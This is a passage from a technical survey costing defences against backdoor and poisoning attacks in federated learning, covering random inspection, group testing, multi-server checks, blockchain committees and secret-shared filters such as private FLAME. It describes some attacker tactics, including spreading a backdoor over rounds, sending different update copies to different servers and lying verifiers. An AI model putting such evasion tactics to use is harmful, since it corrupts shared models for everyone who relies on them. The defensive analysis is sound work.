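| 1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Inspecting a random 10% of rounds cuts the average work by 90% and still catches a persistent attacker almost every time, but it does very little against the single-round model replacement that Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated. Adding a norm bound in every round, which takes about 2d operations per client, partly fixes this. An attacker who can no longer replace the model at once has to spread the backdoor over many rounds, which gives random inspection more chances to catch it.

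The formula assumes that the attacker can't predict which rounds the server will inspect, so the server should wait until a round's updates have arrived before deciding whether to inspect them. It also assumes that q stays the same from round to round. If the check can't detect a particular attack, q is zero, and inspecting more rounds doesn't help.

Catching an attacker late is less useful than blocking it. With p = 10% and a perfect check, nine poisoned rounds get through on average before the first detection. The server can keep old copies of the model and restore one, but the start of the attack is unknown, and restoring an old copy also discards honest clients' work. Banning the client prevents little further harm when each phone takes part only about twice, as in Google's Japanese keyboard model.

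Inspecting randomly chosen rounds reduces the average delay but not the longest one. DeepSight would still need nine hours on one processor for an inspected round with 6,500 phones. If a check tests clients one at a time, the server can instead examine a random 10% of them in every round, which would take about 54 minutes if the full check took nine hours. Each malicious update then has a 90% chance of entering the average unexamined. DeepSight doesn't fit this scheme perfectly, because it clusters the clients and would have fewer to compare.

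### Sums of small groups

If the server adds the updates in groups of g and inspects only the sums, it has n/g vectors to check. Tests that run every model then take 1/g as much computation, and pairwise comparisons take about 1/g² as much. With 10,000 clients in groups of ten, comparing all the groups takes 10¹³ operations instead of 10¹⁵. Forming the sums adds only about nd operations.

Grouping also suits secure aggregation, since the server needs only each group's sum. *SAFELearning* (2021), an early design of this kind, assigns clients to groups at random and does not reveal the assignment until everyone has uploaded, so attackers can't arrange to share a group. The server then receives only the highest binary digits of each group's sum, which reveal a hugely scaled update but little about honest ones. An update that stays within a norm bound may not change these digits at all.

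Averaging also hides the attacker. Suppose that a malicious update differs from the honest mean by Δ, and that honest updates spread around that mean with standard deviation s. In an average of g updates, the malicious shift shrinks to Δ/g, while the random spread shrinks only to s/√g. The shift relative to the spread is therefore

(Δ/s) / √g

If a malicious update stands out by six standard deviations when checked on its own, it stands out by three in a group of four and by less than two in a group of ten.

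Rejecting a group also discards the updates of its honest members. If a share φ of clients is malicious and the groups are random, a group of g clients contains at least one malicious client with probability 1 − (1 − φ)^g. With 1% malicious clients and groups of ten, the server would reject almost 10% of all updates to remove that 1%. With 20% malicious clients, it would reject 89%.

Regrouping clients can help the server tell honest clients from malicious ones. In *SMTFL* (2025), the members of a group share one score, and the server can place three clients from a suspicious group in different groups in later rounds. An honest client's new groups should then score well, while a malicious client keeps lowering its groups' scores. This requires the same clients to return often, so it suits hospitals better than phones.

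### Group testing

Testing clients in overlapping groups can identify individual malicious clients within a single round. The idea comes from medical screening, where a laboratory tests a mixture of samples from several people and, if the result is negative, concludes that all of them are healthy. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applied this to federated learning. If the tests are perfect, any client in at least one group that tests negative must be honest, and only clients whose groups all test positive remain suspect.

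In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four. The server ran each group's combined model on 100 validation images and clustered the groups by performance and by the main direction in which their last-layer weights varied. It treated the best-performing cluster as clean. Because some tests give wrong results, a decoder then used all eight results to estimate how likely each client was to be malicious.

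The server used this procedure only once, in the first or fifth round, and excluded the clients it identified from the rest of training. One version of the method removed as many clients as the server estimated to be malicious. The other removed every client whose likelihood crossed a threshold. The attackers relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, or melanomas as harmless moles in a collection of skin images. With five malicious clients, the shares of horses or melanomas that the model misclassified in this way, followed by its ordinary accuracy, were (in per cent):

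| Defence | CIFAR-10 | Skin images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 / 78.1 | 38.7 / 60.3 |
| RFA | 25.2 / 79.7 | 38.5 / 61.7 |
| FedGT, estimated number | 18.6 / 79.5 | 22.7 / 61.4 |
| FedGT, threshold | 5.3 / 76.5 | 17.7 / 54.9 |
| Server knows the attackers | 3.7 / 80.5 | 20.0 / 61.0 |

The threshold version stopped more of the attack but also excluded more honest clients. This reduced accuracy, especially on the skin images, where the clients' data differed widely.

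These attacks are much easier to detect than a backdoor. A model that misclassifies horses as deer makes mistakes on ordinary pictures of horses, which the server measured using its validation images. A backdoor with a secret trigger would not change the model's results on those images. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that the server can use any test on the group sums, but a test for backdoors would have to detect a signal that averaging has already weakened.

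The procedure also saves little computation at this size. The server tests eight models instead of 15, or 12 instead of 30 in a larger experiment with groups of six. Each client takes part in about two groups on average, which roughly doubles the traffic in the testing round. The larger benefit is privacy, because the server can't isolate the total of fewer than four clients, no matter how it combines the eight sums. This protection equals that of secure aggregation among four clients.

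Group testing fails when every group contains a malicious client, because the server may then suspect everyone. For the 15-client design, Xhemrishi and colleagues set the limit at five malicious clients, which keeps the probability of this below 20% if their positions are random. Exact decoding is also impractical for larger systems, because it tracks up to 2^G combinations of results for G groups. That is 256 for eight groups and 4,096 for 12, but more than 10³⁰ for 100, so larger systems would need an approximate decoder.

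Testing in every round makes identification more reliable. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, tested different groups of clients in each of 20 rounds and combined the results. With five attackers among 15 clients and similar data on every client, repetition raised FedGT's F1 score on CIFAR-10 from 0.58 to 0.96, where 1 means no missed attackers and no false accusations. When clients had different kinds of data, the score rose only from 0.44 to 0.50. A second method, which gives clients points by comparing how groups perform within and between rounds, reached 0.84 in that case.

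Repeated testing also repeats the extra traffic and can weaken the clients' privacy. Late in training, a client's model changes little between rounds. If clients A, B, C and D form a group in one round and A, B, C and E in the next, the server can subtract one group's sum from the other's to approximate the difference between the models of D and E. The guarantee that no combination of sums isolates fewer than four clients holds within one round, and *Detect & Score* leaves open how to design groups that preserve it across several.

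## Dividing readable updates among several servers

A federation that wants to keep the full check can spread it over several servers. Wang and colleagues suggested this but did not say how to split the work. For a defence that compares every pair of updates, m servers can divide the clients, the coordinates or the pairs. These options differ in computation, traffic and how much of each update a server can read. The last difference matters because a server can sometimes reconstruct a client's data from a readable update.

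### Dividing the clients

The simplest arrangement divides n clients equally among m servers. Each server compares its clients' updates with one another and adds up the ones it accepts, and one server then combines the m sums. With 1,000 clients and ten servers, each server compares 4,950 pairs, for a total of 49,500. A single server would compare 499,500. Dividing the clients therefore reduces the number of comparisons per server by a factor of about m², and the total by a factor of about m.

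The other 450,000 pairs consist of clients on different servers, and no server compares them. For example, FoolsGold would miss ten similar fake clients if the attacker placed one on each server. The total work falls only because the servers skip these comparisons, so a single server could save just as much computation by sorting the clients into ten groups and comparing only within each group.

Defences that examine each update separately work just as well when the updates are divided among several servers. If m servers use DeepSight to check n models, each can run n/m of them and exchange only short records of the outputs for the final clustering. The running time falls by a factor of almost m, while the total work stays the same.

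### Dividing the coordinates

The servers can still compare every pair of updates if each server takes d/m coordinates of every update. An inner product is a sum over coordinates, so each server can compute its part of the sum. Take the updates (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 0, 1, 5). A server with the first two coordinates gets 2, a server with the last two gets 23, and the total of 25 is the exact inner product. A coordinating server adds up the parts for every pair and computes all the distances and angles. Krum, FoolsGold and FLAME's filter then accept and reject the same clients as they would on a single server.

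Each of the m servers does 1/m of the work and, for n clients, sends the coordinator about n²/2 numbers, whatever the size of the model. That is 2 megabytes for 1,000 clients and 200 megabytes for 10,000. The coordinator sends back a list of accepted clients, and each server averages its own coordinates of those clients' updates.

The coordinate-wise median needs no exchange of inner products. *DETOX* (2019), a method for training on a cluster of machines, uses this property to speed up the medians in Bulyan. Cutting the vectors into equal pieces and processing them in parallel made robust aggregation two to four times as fast. Defences that run the clients' models can't divide the work this way as easily, because a forward pass needs all of a model's parameters.

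### Dividing the pairs

Servers can also work with whole updates and still compare every pair. Suppose that m servers form a square grid and that the clients are split into √m groups. The server in row a and column b receives the updates from groups a and b and compares those in one group with those in the other. The server in row b and column a receives the same updates, so the two servers each take half of the pairs. Servers on the diagonal compare updates within one group. Every server then makes about n²/(2m) comparisons, but each update has to go to every server in one row and one column, which is 2√m − 1 servers, or seven when m is 16.

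Kleinheksel and Somani (2016), in *Scaling Distributed All-Pairs Algorithms*, found an arrangement that needs about half as many copies. With seven servers and seven groups of updates, both numbered from 0 to 6, server i receives groups i, i + 1 and i + 3, starting again from 0 after 6. Each update goes to three servers, and any two groups are together on exactly one server. In general, k copies of each update are enough for at most k(k − 1) + 1 servers. They tested the method on gene data, where eight computers were seven times as fast as one and each process needed about a third of the memory. With two computers, the speed was inconsistent and lower than expected.

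Copying also lets a malicious client send a harmless update to the servers that compare it and a backdoored one to the server that adds it to the model. To prevent this, the servers have to exchange a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of every copy they receive.

### Time, traffic and energy for 10,000 clients

The following figures are for 10,000 clients, a model with 11 million parameters and 16 servers. Each server sustains 10¹³ operations per second and receives data at ten gigabits per second.

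| | One server | Clients divided | Coordinates divided | Pairs divided (grid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to receive updates | 5.9 min | 22 s | 22 s | 2.9 min |
| Time to compare them | 110 s | 0.4 s | 7 s | 7 s |
| Total operations | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10¹³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Pairs compared | 100% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Upload per client | 44 MB | 44 MB | 44 MB | 308 MB |
| Traffic between servers | None | 0.7 GB | 3 GB | 0.3 GB |
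| What each server can read | All updates | 625 whole updates | 1/16 of every update | Up to 5,000 whole updates |

Dividing the coordinates is the best of the exact methods here. The whole process takes about half a minute, including 2.4 seconds for the coordinator to receive the partial inner products, compared with almost eight minutes on one server. Most of the time saved comes from receiving the updates in parallel. Dividing the pairs saves less because each server still has to receive up to half of the updates.

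Exact division doesn't save any computing energy. If one server draws P watts for t seconds, m servers that share the same work each draw P watts for t/m seconds, and

m × P × t/m = P × t

At 720 watts per server, including cooling, the comparisons take about 79 kilojoules in total, whether one server does them or 16. If network traffic takes 0.01 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, as assumed earlier, exchanging partial inner products adds another 108 kilojoules, though servers in the same building would need far less. Dividing the pairs requires sending 2,640 gigabytes of extra copies, which takes 26 kilowatt-hours (about 95,000 kilojoules) per round. Dividing the clients reduces the energy for comparisons to 5 kilojoules, but only because the servers skip 94% of the pairs.

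A company that only wants a faster check can put 16 machines in one data centre, where it can read every update no matter how the machines divide the work. Independent operators can limit what each of them reads, but they have to trust one another's results.

### When attackers fill a group

Dividing the clients also makes it easier for attackers to outnumber honest clients locally. Suppose that 30 of 100 clients are malicious and that the servers randomly sort all 100 into ten groups of ten. If C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, the probability that a given group contains exactly k attackers is

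C(30, k) × C(70, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

Summing over k = 5 to 10 gives a 13.8% chance that attackers make up at least half of that group. The chance that this happens in at least one of the ten groups is 87%. Treating the groups as independent would give 77%, which is too low because a group with few attackers leaves more of them for the others.

FLAME's filter can't work properly in such a group because it accepts only a cluster of at least six of the ten clients, and at most five are honest. Krum's limit is even lower, at three malicious updates out of ten. Thirty attackers stay within that limit only if every group gets exactly three, which happens about once in 47,000 random assignments. If a single server had all 100 updates, the 30 attackers would be well within Krum's limit for that many updates.

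Larger groups are safer. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied a server that picks a few clients at random each round, which carries the same risk as sorting clients into random groups. If β is the overall share of malicious clients and α is the share that the defence can tolerate in a group, a sufficient group size is

ln(T/(1 − p)) / D, where D = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β))

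Here T is the number of random groups over the whole training run, and p is the desired probability that all of them stay within the limit. For ten groups per round, 3,000 rounds and a 99% chance that honest clients have a majority in every group, the formula gives 177 clients per group if 30% of all clients are malicious. It gives 33 if 10% are malicious and 11 if 1% are. A round with 6,500 phones has room for more than 30 groups of the largest size, but the brain-tumour study had 71 participants, which is too few for one such group.

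These calculations hold only if attackers can't choose their groups. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) makes this objection to DETOX, whose guarantees depend heavily on placing attackers at random. If the 30 attackers could choose their groups, they could fill three or make up half of six.

### Edge servers and shards

Hierarchical federated learning already divides clients into groups, mainly to shorten the distance that updates travel. Devices send their updates to a nearby edge server, which combines them and passes the result to a central cloud server. *SHFL* (2024) applies a defence first to the devices' updates and then to the edge servers' results. The second defence is necessary because attackers who control a group can influence its result almost as they like. But if the groups have different kinds of data, the cloud server may reject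 an honest group's result because it is unusual, which discards the updates of all the group's clients.

Edge servers' areas can also overlap. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024) found that malicious clients in an area covered by two servers make backdoor attacks more effective. This is probably because their updates reach the shared model through both servers. Neural Cleanse, a method that searches a trained model for triggers, substantially reduced the attack success rate.

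*ScaleSFL* (Madill, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) divides both the clients and the computers that check their updates into groups called shards. If K checkers each evaluate all n updates, they make nK evaluations. With S shards, each shard has n/S updates and K/S checkers, so it makes nK/S² evaluations, and the total across shards is nK/S. For 64 clients, eight checkers and eight shards, the total falls from 512 to 64. However, each update then has one checker instead of eight, so a single dishonest checker can decide whether the shard accepts it.

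In tests with eight simulated checkers on one desktop computer, the number of updates evaluated per second grew in proportion to the number of shards. The tests included no malicious updates, so they did not measure protection against them. Madill and colleagues argue that attackers who take over a shard can disrupt only that shard, because checkers from all the shards must agree before its result enters the shared model. They also suggest grouping clients by region to reduce delays, but acknowledge that a takeover becomes possible without random assignment.

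### Blockchain committees

Wang and colleagues also named blockchains as a promising way to divide the checking. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold identical copies of and extend only when they agree on the next entry. In federated learning, a committee of clients or servers usually checks the updates and records its decisions on the blockchain.

Many of these committees repeat the check instead of dividing it. In *Blockchain-Empowered Cyber-Secure Federated Learning for Trustworthy Edge Computing* (2024), committee members test the updates on their own data, and each update receives the median of their scores. Training participants with good trust scores form the next committee. The median protects against a minority of dishonest members, but if all K members test every update, they do K times as much work as one server.

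Reaching agreement adds traffic. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes a three-phase procedure, adapted from a standard protocol for computers that may send false messages, in which the members also check the quality of a proposed model. *LiteChain* (2025) gives formulas for the delay in a similar procedure. One member sends the proposed model to the other members, they check it and send each other their verdicts, and then all devices update their copies of the blockchain. With 15 members and a 44-megabyte model, the 14 copies sent for one proposal total 616 megabytes. BlockDFL limits this traffic by using a small, randomly selected committee.

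*FWeb3* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared committees of 5, 15 and 25 members with a single aggregator, for 10 to 100 clients. The committees always added more time to the round than the single aggregator did, and the difference grew with committee size. The paper therefore recommends a single aggregator for large deployments where speed matters most.

They also trained ResNet-18 with 20 clients in several parts of the world, using one aggregator and a public test version of the Ethereum blockchain. An average round took 153 seconds:

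| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Training on the clients | 85.3 |
| Blockchain transactions | 32.6 |
| Combining and evaluating updates | 28.5 |
| Sending data | 5.2 |
| Encryption | 1.3 |

Recording the round took longer than combining and evaluating the updates. At February 2026 prices, the transaction fees would have been about $0.58 per round on the main Ethereum network, or roughly $1,700 for 3,000 rounds. The blockchain's capacity would limit larger rounds. Yan and colleagues give Ethereum's capacity as 25 to 30 transactions per second, so 6,500 phones that each made one transaction would need about four minutes, even if nobody else was using the network.

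Some published delays leave out part of the waiting time. *iGRAIL* (2026), which presents a blockchain-based system for healthcare, reports how long ten transactions took to execute, but notes that a real network would add time for queuing, including the transaction in a block and making it final.

Storage is less of a problem if the blockchain holds only hashes and the updates are stored elsewhere. *BlocksecRT-DETR* (2026) simulated a traffic system in which roadside units check vehicles' updates, and the record was still below 12 kilobytes after 15 rounds. A hash proves that nobody has changed an update since the client submitted it, but doesn't show whether the update contains a backdoor.

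The roadside units divide the work, so with N clients and K units, the busiest unit checks N/K updates, rounded up. Nine units can therefore handle 25 clients in the time one unit needs for three. This speed-up follows from the simulation's assumption that the units work in parallel. Dividing the work also gives a dishonest unit sole control over the updates it checks, unless other units repeat its work.

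### What lying verifiers did to a backdoor filter

*FedBlock* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides direct evidence on backdoors. In each round, 15 verifiers each score seven randomly chosen clients out of 30, using only the last layer of each model. Each verifier applies two tests. The first measures the difference between a client's last layer and the average, and flags the client if this difference points more directly against the average change in that layer than the median client's does. The second sorts the clients into two clusters and flags the cluster that contains the least trusted client. A client scores 0 if both tests flag it, 1 if neither does and ½ otherwise. A program on the blockchain averages each client's scores over time and uses the result to weight that client's updates.

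Rounds were at least three times as fast as with FedGrad, a similar filter that runs on one server. But the 15 verifiers make 105 checks for 30 updates, an average of 3.5 per client, so the shorter time doesn't imply less total work. Because the choice is random, all 15 verifiers miss a given client with probability (23/30)¹⁵, or 1.9%, and at least one of the 30 clients goes unchecked in about 44% of rounds. An unchecked client keeps its previous trust score, which starts at the maximum of 1.

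With honest verifiers, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1%, although a quarter of the clients were malicious. It rose sharply when some verifiers submitted random scores or reversed the correct ones:

| Share of lying verifiers | Attack success, random scores (%) | Attack success, reversed scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 17.9 | 58.2 |
| 20% | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| 30% | 64.3 | 76.5 |

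Each client gets so few checks that a few lying verifiers can change many scores, and the average carries their influence into later rounds. Nguyen and colleagues responded by accepting only clients with a trust score above ½ as verifiers, which lowered the attack success rate to 0.5% for both kinds of lying. An attacker might get around this rule by having some of its clients train honestly to earn trust and lie only as verifiers, while others send the backdoored updates.

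### Servers that fail or lie

If a server fails, the damage depends on how the servers divide the work. When they divide the clients, the round loses n/m updates but can continue. When they divide the coordinates, the coordinator can no longer compute exact distances, and nobody can update the d/m parameters assigned to the failed server. When they divide the pairs, the other servers still have copies of every update and can take over the failed server's comparisons.

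A malicious server can do more harm than one that breaks down. If it handles a group of clients, it can replace the sum of their updates with a backdoored update. If it handles a subset of the coordinates, it can change those parameters directly. It can also falsify its partial inner products to make an honest client look like an outlier or a malicious client look normal, and the coordinator can't detect this from the totals.

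A second server with the same coordinates can detect wrong inner products without recomputing them all. Let X be the table of coordinates, with one row per client, and let G be the table of inner products that the first server reports, which should equal XXᵀ. After receiving G, the coordinator picks a random list r of zeros and ones, and the second server computes X(Xᵀr). If the result differs from Gr by more than rounding error, one of the servers has returned a wrong result. This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, misses a wrong table at most half the time, so 20 tests miss it at most once in a million. For 10,000 clients, 20 tests take less than 1% of the work of recomputing the table. But every client has to upload its update twice, and the two servers must not collude.

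Full replication protects against malicious servers without relying on any particular server. In *Garfield* (Guerraoui, Guirguis and colleagues, 2020), every server collects the updates and combines them with a robust rule. The servers then exchange their models and apply a robust rule again. Tolerating one malicious server takes at least four servers, and tolerating two takes at least seven. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) sets the same minimum. With four servers, each client uploads four copies of its update, and the servers together do at least four times as much checking as a single server would.

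In Garfield's tests on a computing cluster, protecting against one malicious server added 33% overhead. Communication made up more than 75% of the total overhead of protecting against malicious machines, and robust aggregation made up less than 11%. The cluster had fast connections, so communication would probably make up an even larger share with phones.

Replication matters most when the servers are easy to attack. In *Fed-MS*, Qi, Ma and colleagues consider edge servers inherently unreliable, partly because they are often outdoors. A federation that adds edge servers to speed up its checks may therefore need even more servers to guard against compromised ones.

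## Filtering updates that no server can read

Each arrangement in the previous section lets some server read at least part of every update. Servers can also run a full filter without reading any part of an update if each client sends secret shares of its update to two servers that do not collude. The servers compute distances, reject clients and average the remaining updates while holding only these shares.

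Each server can add its shares of the updates without contacting the others, but filters such as Krum and FLAME also multiply, divide and compare values, which requires the servers to exchange messages. A filter that compares every pair of updates needs so many multiplications that a check that takes seconds on readable updates can take hours on shares.

### Multiplying two hidden numbers

Most of the work in computing a cosine distance is multiplying the two updates coordinate by coordinate. Suppose one coordinate is x = 3 in the first update and y = 4 in the second, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The shares below split x into 71 + 32 and y into 55 + 49, so xy is (71 + 32) × (55 + 49). Expanding this product gives four terms, including 71 × 49 and 32 × 55, and neither server has both factors of either of these two.

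The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c. The servers receive shares of all three in advance, but neither knows the numbers themselves.

| | First server | Second server | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 71 | 32 | 3 |
| y | 55 | 49 | 4 |
| a | 30 | 77 | 7 |
| b | 81 | 28 | 9 |
| c = ab | 15 | 48 | 63 |

1. Each server subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of y, and sends both results to the other. Both servers now know that x − a = −4 and y − b = −5. This reveals nothing about x and y, because a and b are random.
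2. The product xy equals (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + c. Each server therefore computes −4 times its share of b, minus 5 times its share of a, plus its share of c. The first server also adds (−4) × (−5) = 20.
3. After wrapping, the servers hold 61 and 51. These add up to 112, which wraps to 12, the product of 3 and 4.

The servers keep the result in shares and add it to the shares for the other coordinates. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* uses the same method to compute Krum's squared distances. Each server subtracts its share of one update from its share of the other, and the servers then jointly square the hidden differences.

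Every multiplication needs a fresh triple, because reusing the mask *a* would reveal the difference between the two numbers it hides. Comparing every pair among 100 updates of 20 million parameters takes about 10¹¹ multiplications. With eight-byte numbers and a separate triple for each multiplication, each server would send the other 1.6 terabytes, which takes 21 minutes at ten gigabits per second. The servers can avoid most of this traffic by masking each update once and using the masked version for every pair. But someone then has to compute the inner product of every pair of masks in advance, so the quadratic work moves to an earlier stage.

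The servers store model parameters, which are decimals, as whole numbers, for example by multiplying them by 1,000, so that 0.25 becomes 250. To multiply 0.25 by 0.5, they multiply 250 by 500 and get 125,000. The correct product, 0.125, should be stored as 125, so the servers have to cut off the last three digits without seeing the number.

### Comparing and clustering

A server cannot tell from its shares which of two hidden numbers is larger. If the servers hold 3 as 71 and 32, and 4 as 20 and 84 (modulo 100), the first server's larger share belongs to the smaller number. To compare the hidden numbers, the servers have to work through their binary digits, including the carries.

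For such steps, the private version of FLAME by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues mostly uses garbled circuits. One server writes the calculation as a network of logic gates. It gives every wire two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's output keys with its input keys. The other server receives one key for each input and can decrypt only one output key per gate. It obtains the final result without learning what the intermediate keys stand for. XOR gates don't need this encryption, so the researchers used chip-design software to build a square-root circuit with as few AND gates as possible. The servers need square roots to compute the lengths of the updates.

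Building HDBSCAN's tree this way would take too long, so private FLAME uses a simpler clustering method, DBSCAN. It treats two clients as neighbours if the distance between them is at most ε. A client with enough neighbours starts a cluster, which grows to include its neighbours and then theirs. The servers repeat the clustering with different values of ε until one cluster contains exactly n/2 + 1 clients. With 100 clients, they accept 51 and reject 49, even if everyone is honest.

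An ordinary program follows only the links it finds between neighbours. When the data is hidden, following only those links would reveal which clients are close together, so the servers have to process every possible link each time and repeat this for each ε.

After the final clustering, the servers reveal which clients they accepted. With the updates still in shares, they scale down the large ones and add up those they accepted. One server then sends its share of the sum to the other, which reconstructs the average and adds the noise. On CIFAR-10, this version rejected every malicious update, while the ordinary version of FLAME accepted a few.

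### Six hours for one round

With 100 clients and a word predictor of about 20 million parameters, one round of private FLAME took 22,081.65 seconds, or about six hours. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues ran it on two servers with Intel Core i9-7960X processors, connected by a ten-gigabit link with a round-trip time of 0.2 milliseconds. A real deployment would probably be slower, because servers run by two independent companies would rarely share a local network.

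*FLAIRS* (Li, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) reprints timings for smaller models to compare them with those of special-purpose hardware. The clustering times are the same for both models because the servers cluster distances rather than parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Clients | Whole round (s) | Clustering (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | 507,000 | 10 | 108.16 | 3.64 |
| Network traffic | 507,000 | 50 | 269.35 | 41.84 |
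| Network traffic | 507,000 | 100 | 876.96 | 253.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 million | 10 | 134.93 | 3.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 million | 50 | 766.12 | 41.84 |

FLAME takes 2.6 seconds for 50 clients on CIFAR-10 when the updates aren't hidden, so hiding them made it almost 300 times slower. Doubling the clients from 50 to 100 multiplied the clustering time by six, which is between the factor of four expected from quadratic growth and the factor of eight expected from cubic growth.

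A simple formula fits all six rounds, including the six-hour one, to within about 8%:

seconds per round ≈ 100 + clustering time + n²d/10⁷

The last term corresponds to about five million multiplications per second on hidden numbers. The graphics processor assumed in earlier sections does a million times as many on readable numbers. The measured slowdown is much smaller because, at this size, the unprotected version spends most of its 2.6 seconds on work other than arithmetic.

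If the formula holds for other sizes, four hospitals could check updates to an 11-million-parameter model in about two minutes. The 71 participants of the brain-tumour study would need roughly an hour and a half. With 1,000 clients, computing the distances alone would take 13 days, and with 6,500 phones and ten million parameters it would take 16 months.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues consider six hours acceptable because phones are often offline and the servers can compute while waiting for them. But the next round can't start until the check is finished. An earlier version of the paper says that the word predictor trains for 5,000 rounds. At six hours per round, the checks would take about three and a half years.

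The two processors use an estimated 2.4 kilowatt-hours in the six-hour round, assuming each draws 165 watts throughout and cooling and other overhead add 20%. The true figure could be higher, because this leaves out memory and network equipment, or lower, because the processors may draw less power while they wait for messages. At the 720 joules per phone assumed earlier, training on 100 phones takes 0.02 kilowatt-hours, so the check would use about 120 times as much energy as the training. Over 5,000 rounds, it would use about 12,000 kilowatt-hours.

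### Letting a server see the distances

The servers can skip the hidden clustering if one of them is allowed access to the distances between updates. In *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning*, one server obtains every pairwise distance but no coordinates, and runs Krum on the distances as usual. Clients don't have to coordinate with each other, so the servers have no leftover masks to remove when a phone drops out.

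The paper describes the overhead as less than a factor of two and the scaling as linear in the number of clients. The amount of data the clients send can grow linearly, but the servers still compute a distance for every pair of clients, so that work grows quadratically. The test ran on a single computer with a model of 1.2 million parameters and only five clients, or ten pairs, which is too few to show quadratic growth.

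The time this saves depends on the size of the model. For 100 clients, clustering took 29% of the round with the small network-traffic model but would take only about 1% with the word predictor. Yordanov's bachelor's thesis, *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning With Backdoor Resilience* (2025), compared a version of FLAME that keeps its calculations hidden throughout with a "leaky" one that reveals intermediate statistics. The pairwise cosines took most of the time in both, and Yordanov concluded that the leaky version saved too little time to justify its weaker privacy.

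Yordanov's versions also guard against servers that deviate from the protocol, whereas private FLAME assumes that both servers follow it. The servers generate the noise without seeing it. They add 12 random numbers between 0 and 1 and subtract 6, which closely approximates a bell curve and needs only additions. Yordanov describes the running times as practical at moderate scale, but the system assumes that no client drops out during a round.

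*MUDGUARD* (2022) describes a filter that several servers can run together even if a minority of them are malicious. It also allows for a malicious majority of clients, in which case the servers can't use a cluster's size to tell whether its members are honest. The servers first compute a cosine similarity for every pair of clients. They then compute the distances between the clients' lists of similarities and use them to cluster the clients with DBSCAN. With n clients and a model of d parameters, the similarities take about n²d/2 multiplications and the distances about n³/2, so the similarities take far longer when d is much larger than n.

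In the published version, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reduced the running time by 66% to 69% and the traffic by 67% to 89%, partly by sharing binary digits instead of whole numbers. They report attack success rates of 0% to 5%, even for an attack designed with the defence in mind. But if the running time grows with the square of the number of clients, adding about 70% more clients would cancel out a threefold saving.

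### Decrypting only masked results

Homomorphic encryption is an alternative to secret sharing. In *PRoVEFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), each client divides its update's coordinates among 2, 4 or 10 servers and encrypts every part. The servers create the encryption key together and can decrypt only if all of them take part, so a single honest server can keep the updates hidden.

Comparing encrypted numbers is slow, so the servers decrypt masked intermediate results instead. They jointly generate an encrypted random number r that none of them knows, and each client multiplies its update by r, which multiplies the squared distances between updates by r². If three squared distances are 4, 9 and 25 and r is 7, the servers decrypt 196, 441 and 1,225. The order is unchanged, so Krum still selects the same update.

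For Krum, the servers subtract the encrypted updates in every pair, square the differences and decrypt the results, which are multiplied by r². They add up the coordinates only after decryption, so they see a masked value for every coordinate of every pair. For the trimmed mean, they decrypt masked differences, whose signs show which of two values is larger. They sort the values with Batcher's network, a fixed sequence of comparisons whose length grows as n log² n instead of n².

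To run FLTrust, the servers multiply each encrypted update by their own trusted update, decrypt the masked products and turn them into trust scores. Each client can send the encrypted inverse of its update's length, but a malicious client could send a false value. Kasyap and colleagues note that the servers can compute the length themselves instead.

With 100,000 parameters and two servers, Krum needed more than 100 seconds of server time for 100 clients. The trimmed mean took 14 seconds for 50 clients and 161 seconds for 100, which is more than 11 times as long, although Batcher's network should need less than three times as many comparisons. Kasyap and colleagues don't explain the difference. They describe FLTrust's running time as moderate and growing in proportion to the number of clients. A client needs only 0.18 seconds with any of the three rules.

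The traffic, in gigabytes per round, was:

| Clients | Krum | Trimmed mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.110 | 0.061 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 3.220 | 0.824 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 13.030 | 2.257 | 0.263 |
| 200 | 26.180 | 5.924 | 0.527 |

Krum's figure for 200 clients is probably wrong. Krum's traffic should grow with the number of pairs of clients, which roughly quadruples, from 4,950 to 19,900, when the number of clients doubles from 100 to 200. The reported traffic only doubles. It comes to 2.63 megabytes per pair with 50 and 100 clients, but 1.32 megabytes with 200. At the earlier rate, 200 clients would need 52.4 gigabytes, almost exactly twice the printed value. The other two columns grow as expected, with FLTrust's traffic doubling and the trimmed mean's rising 2.6-fold, in line with n log² n.

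These figures are for a very small model. If traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 200 clients with an 11-million-parameter model would generate 58 gigabytes of traffic with FLTrust, 650 with the trimmed mean and 5,800 with Krum, using the corrected figure. Sending this traffic at ten gigabits per second would take 46 seconds, nine minutes and 77 minutes, respectively.

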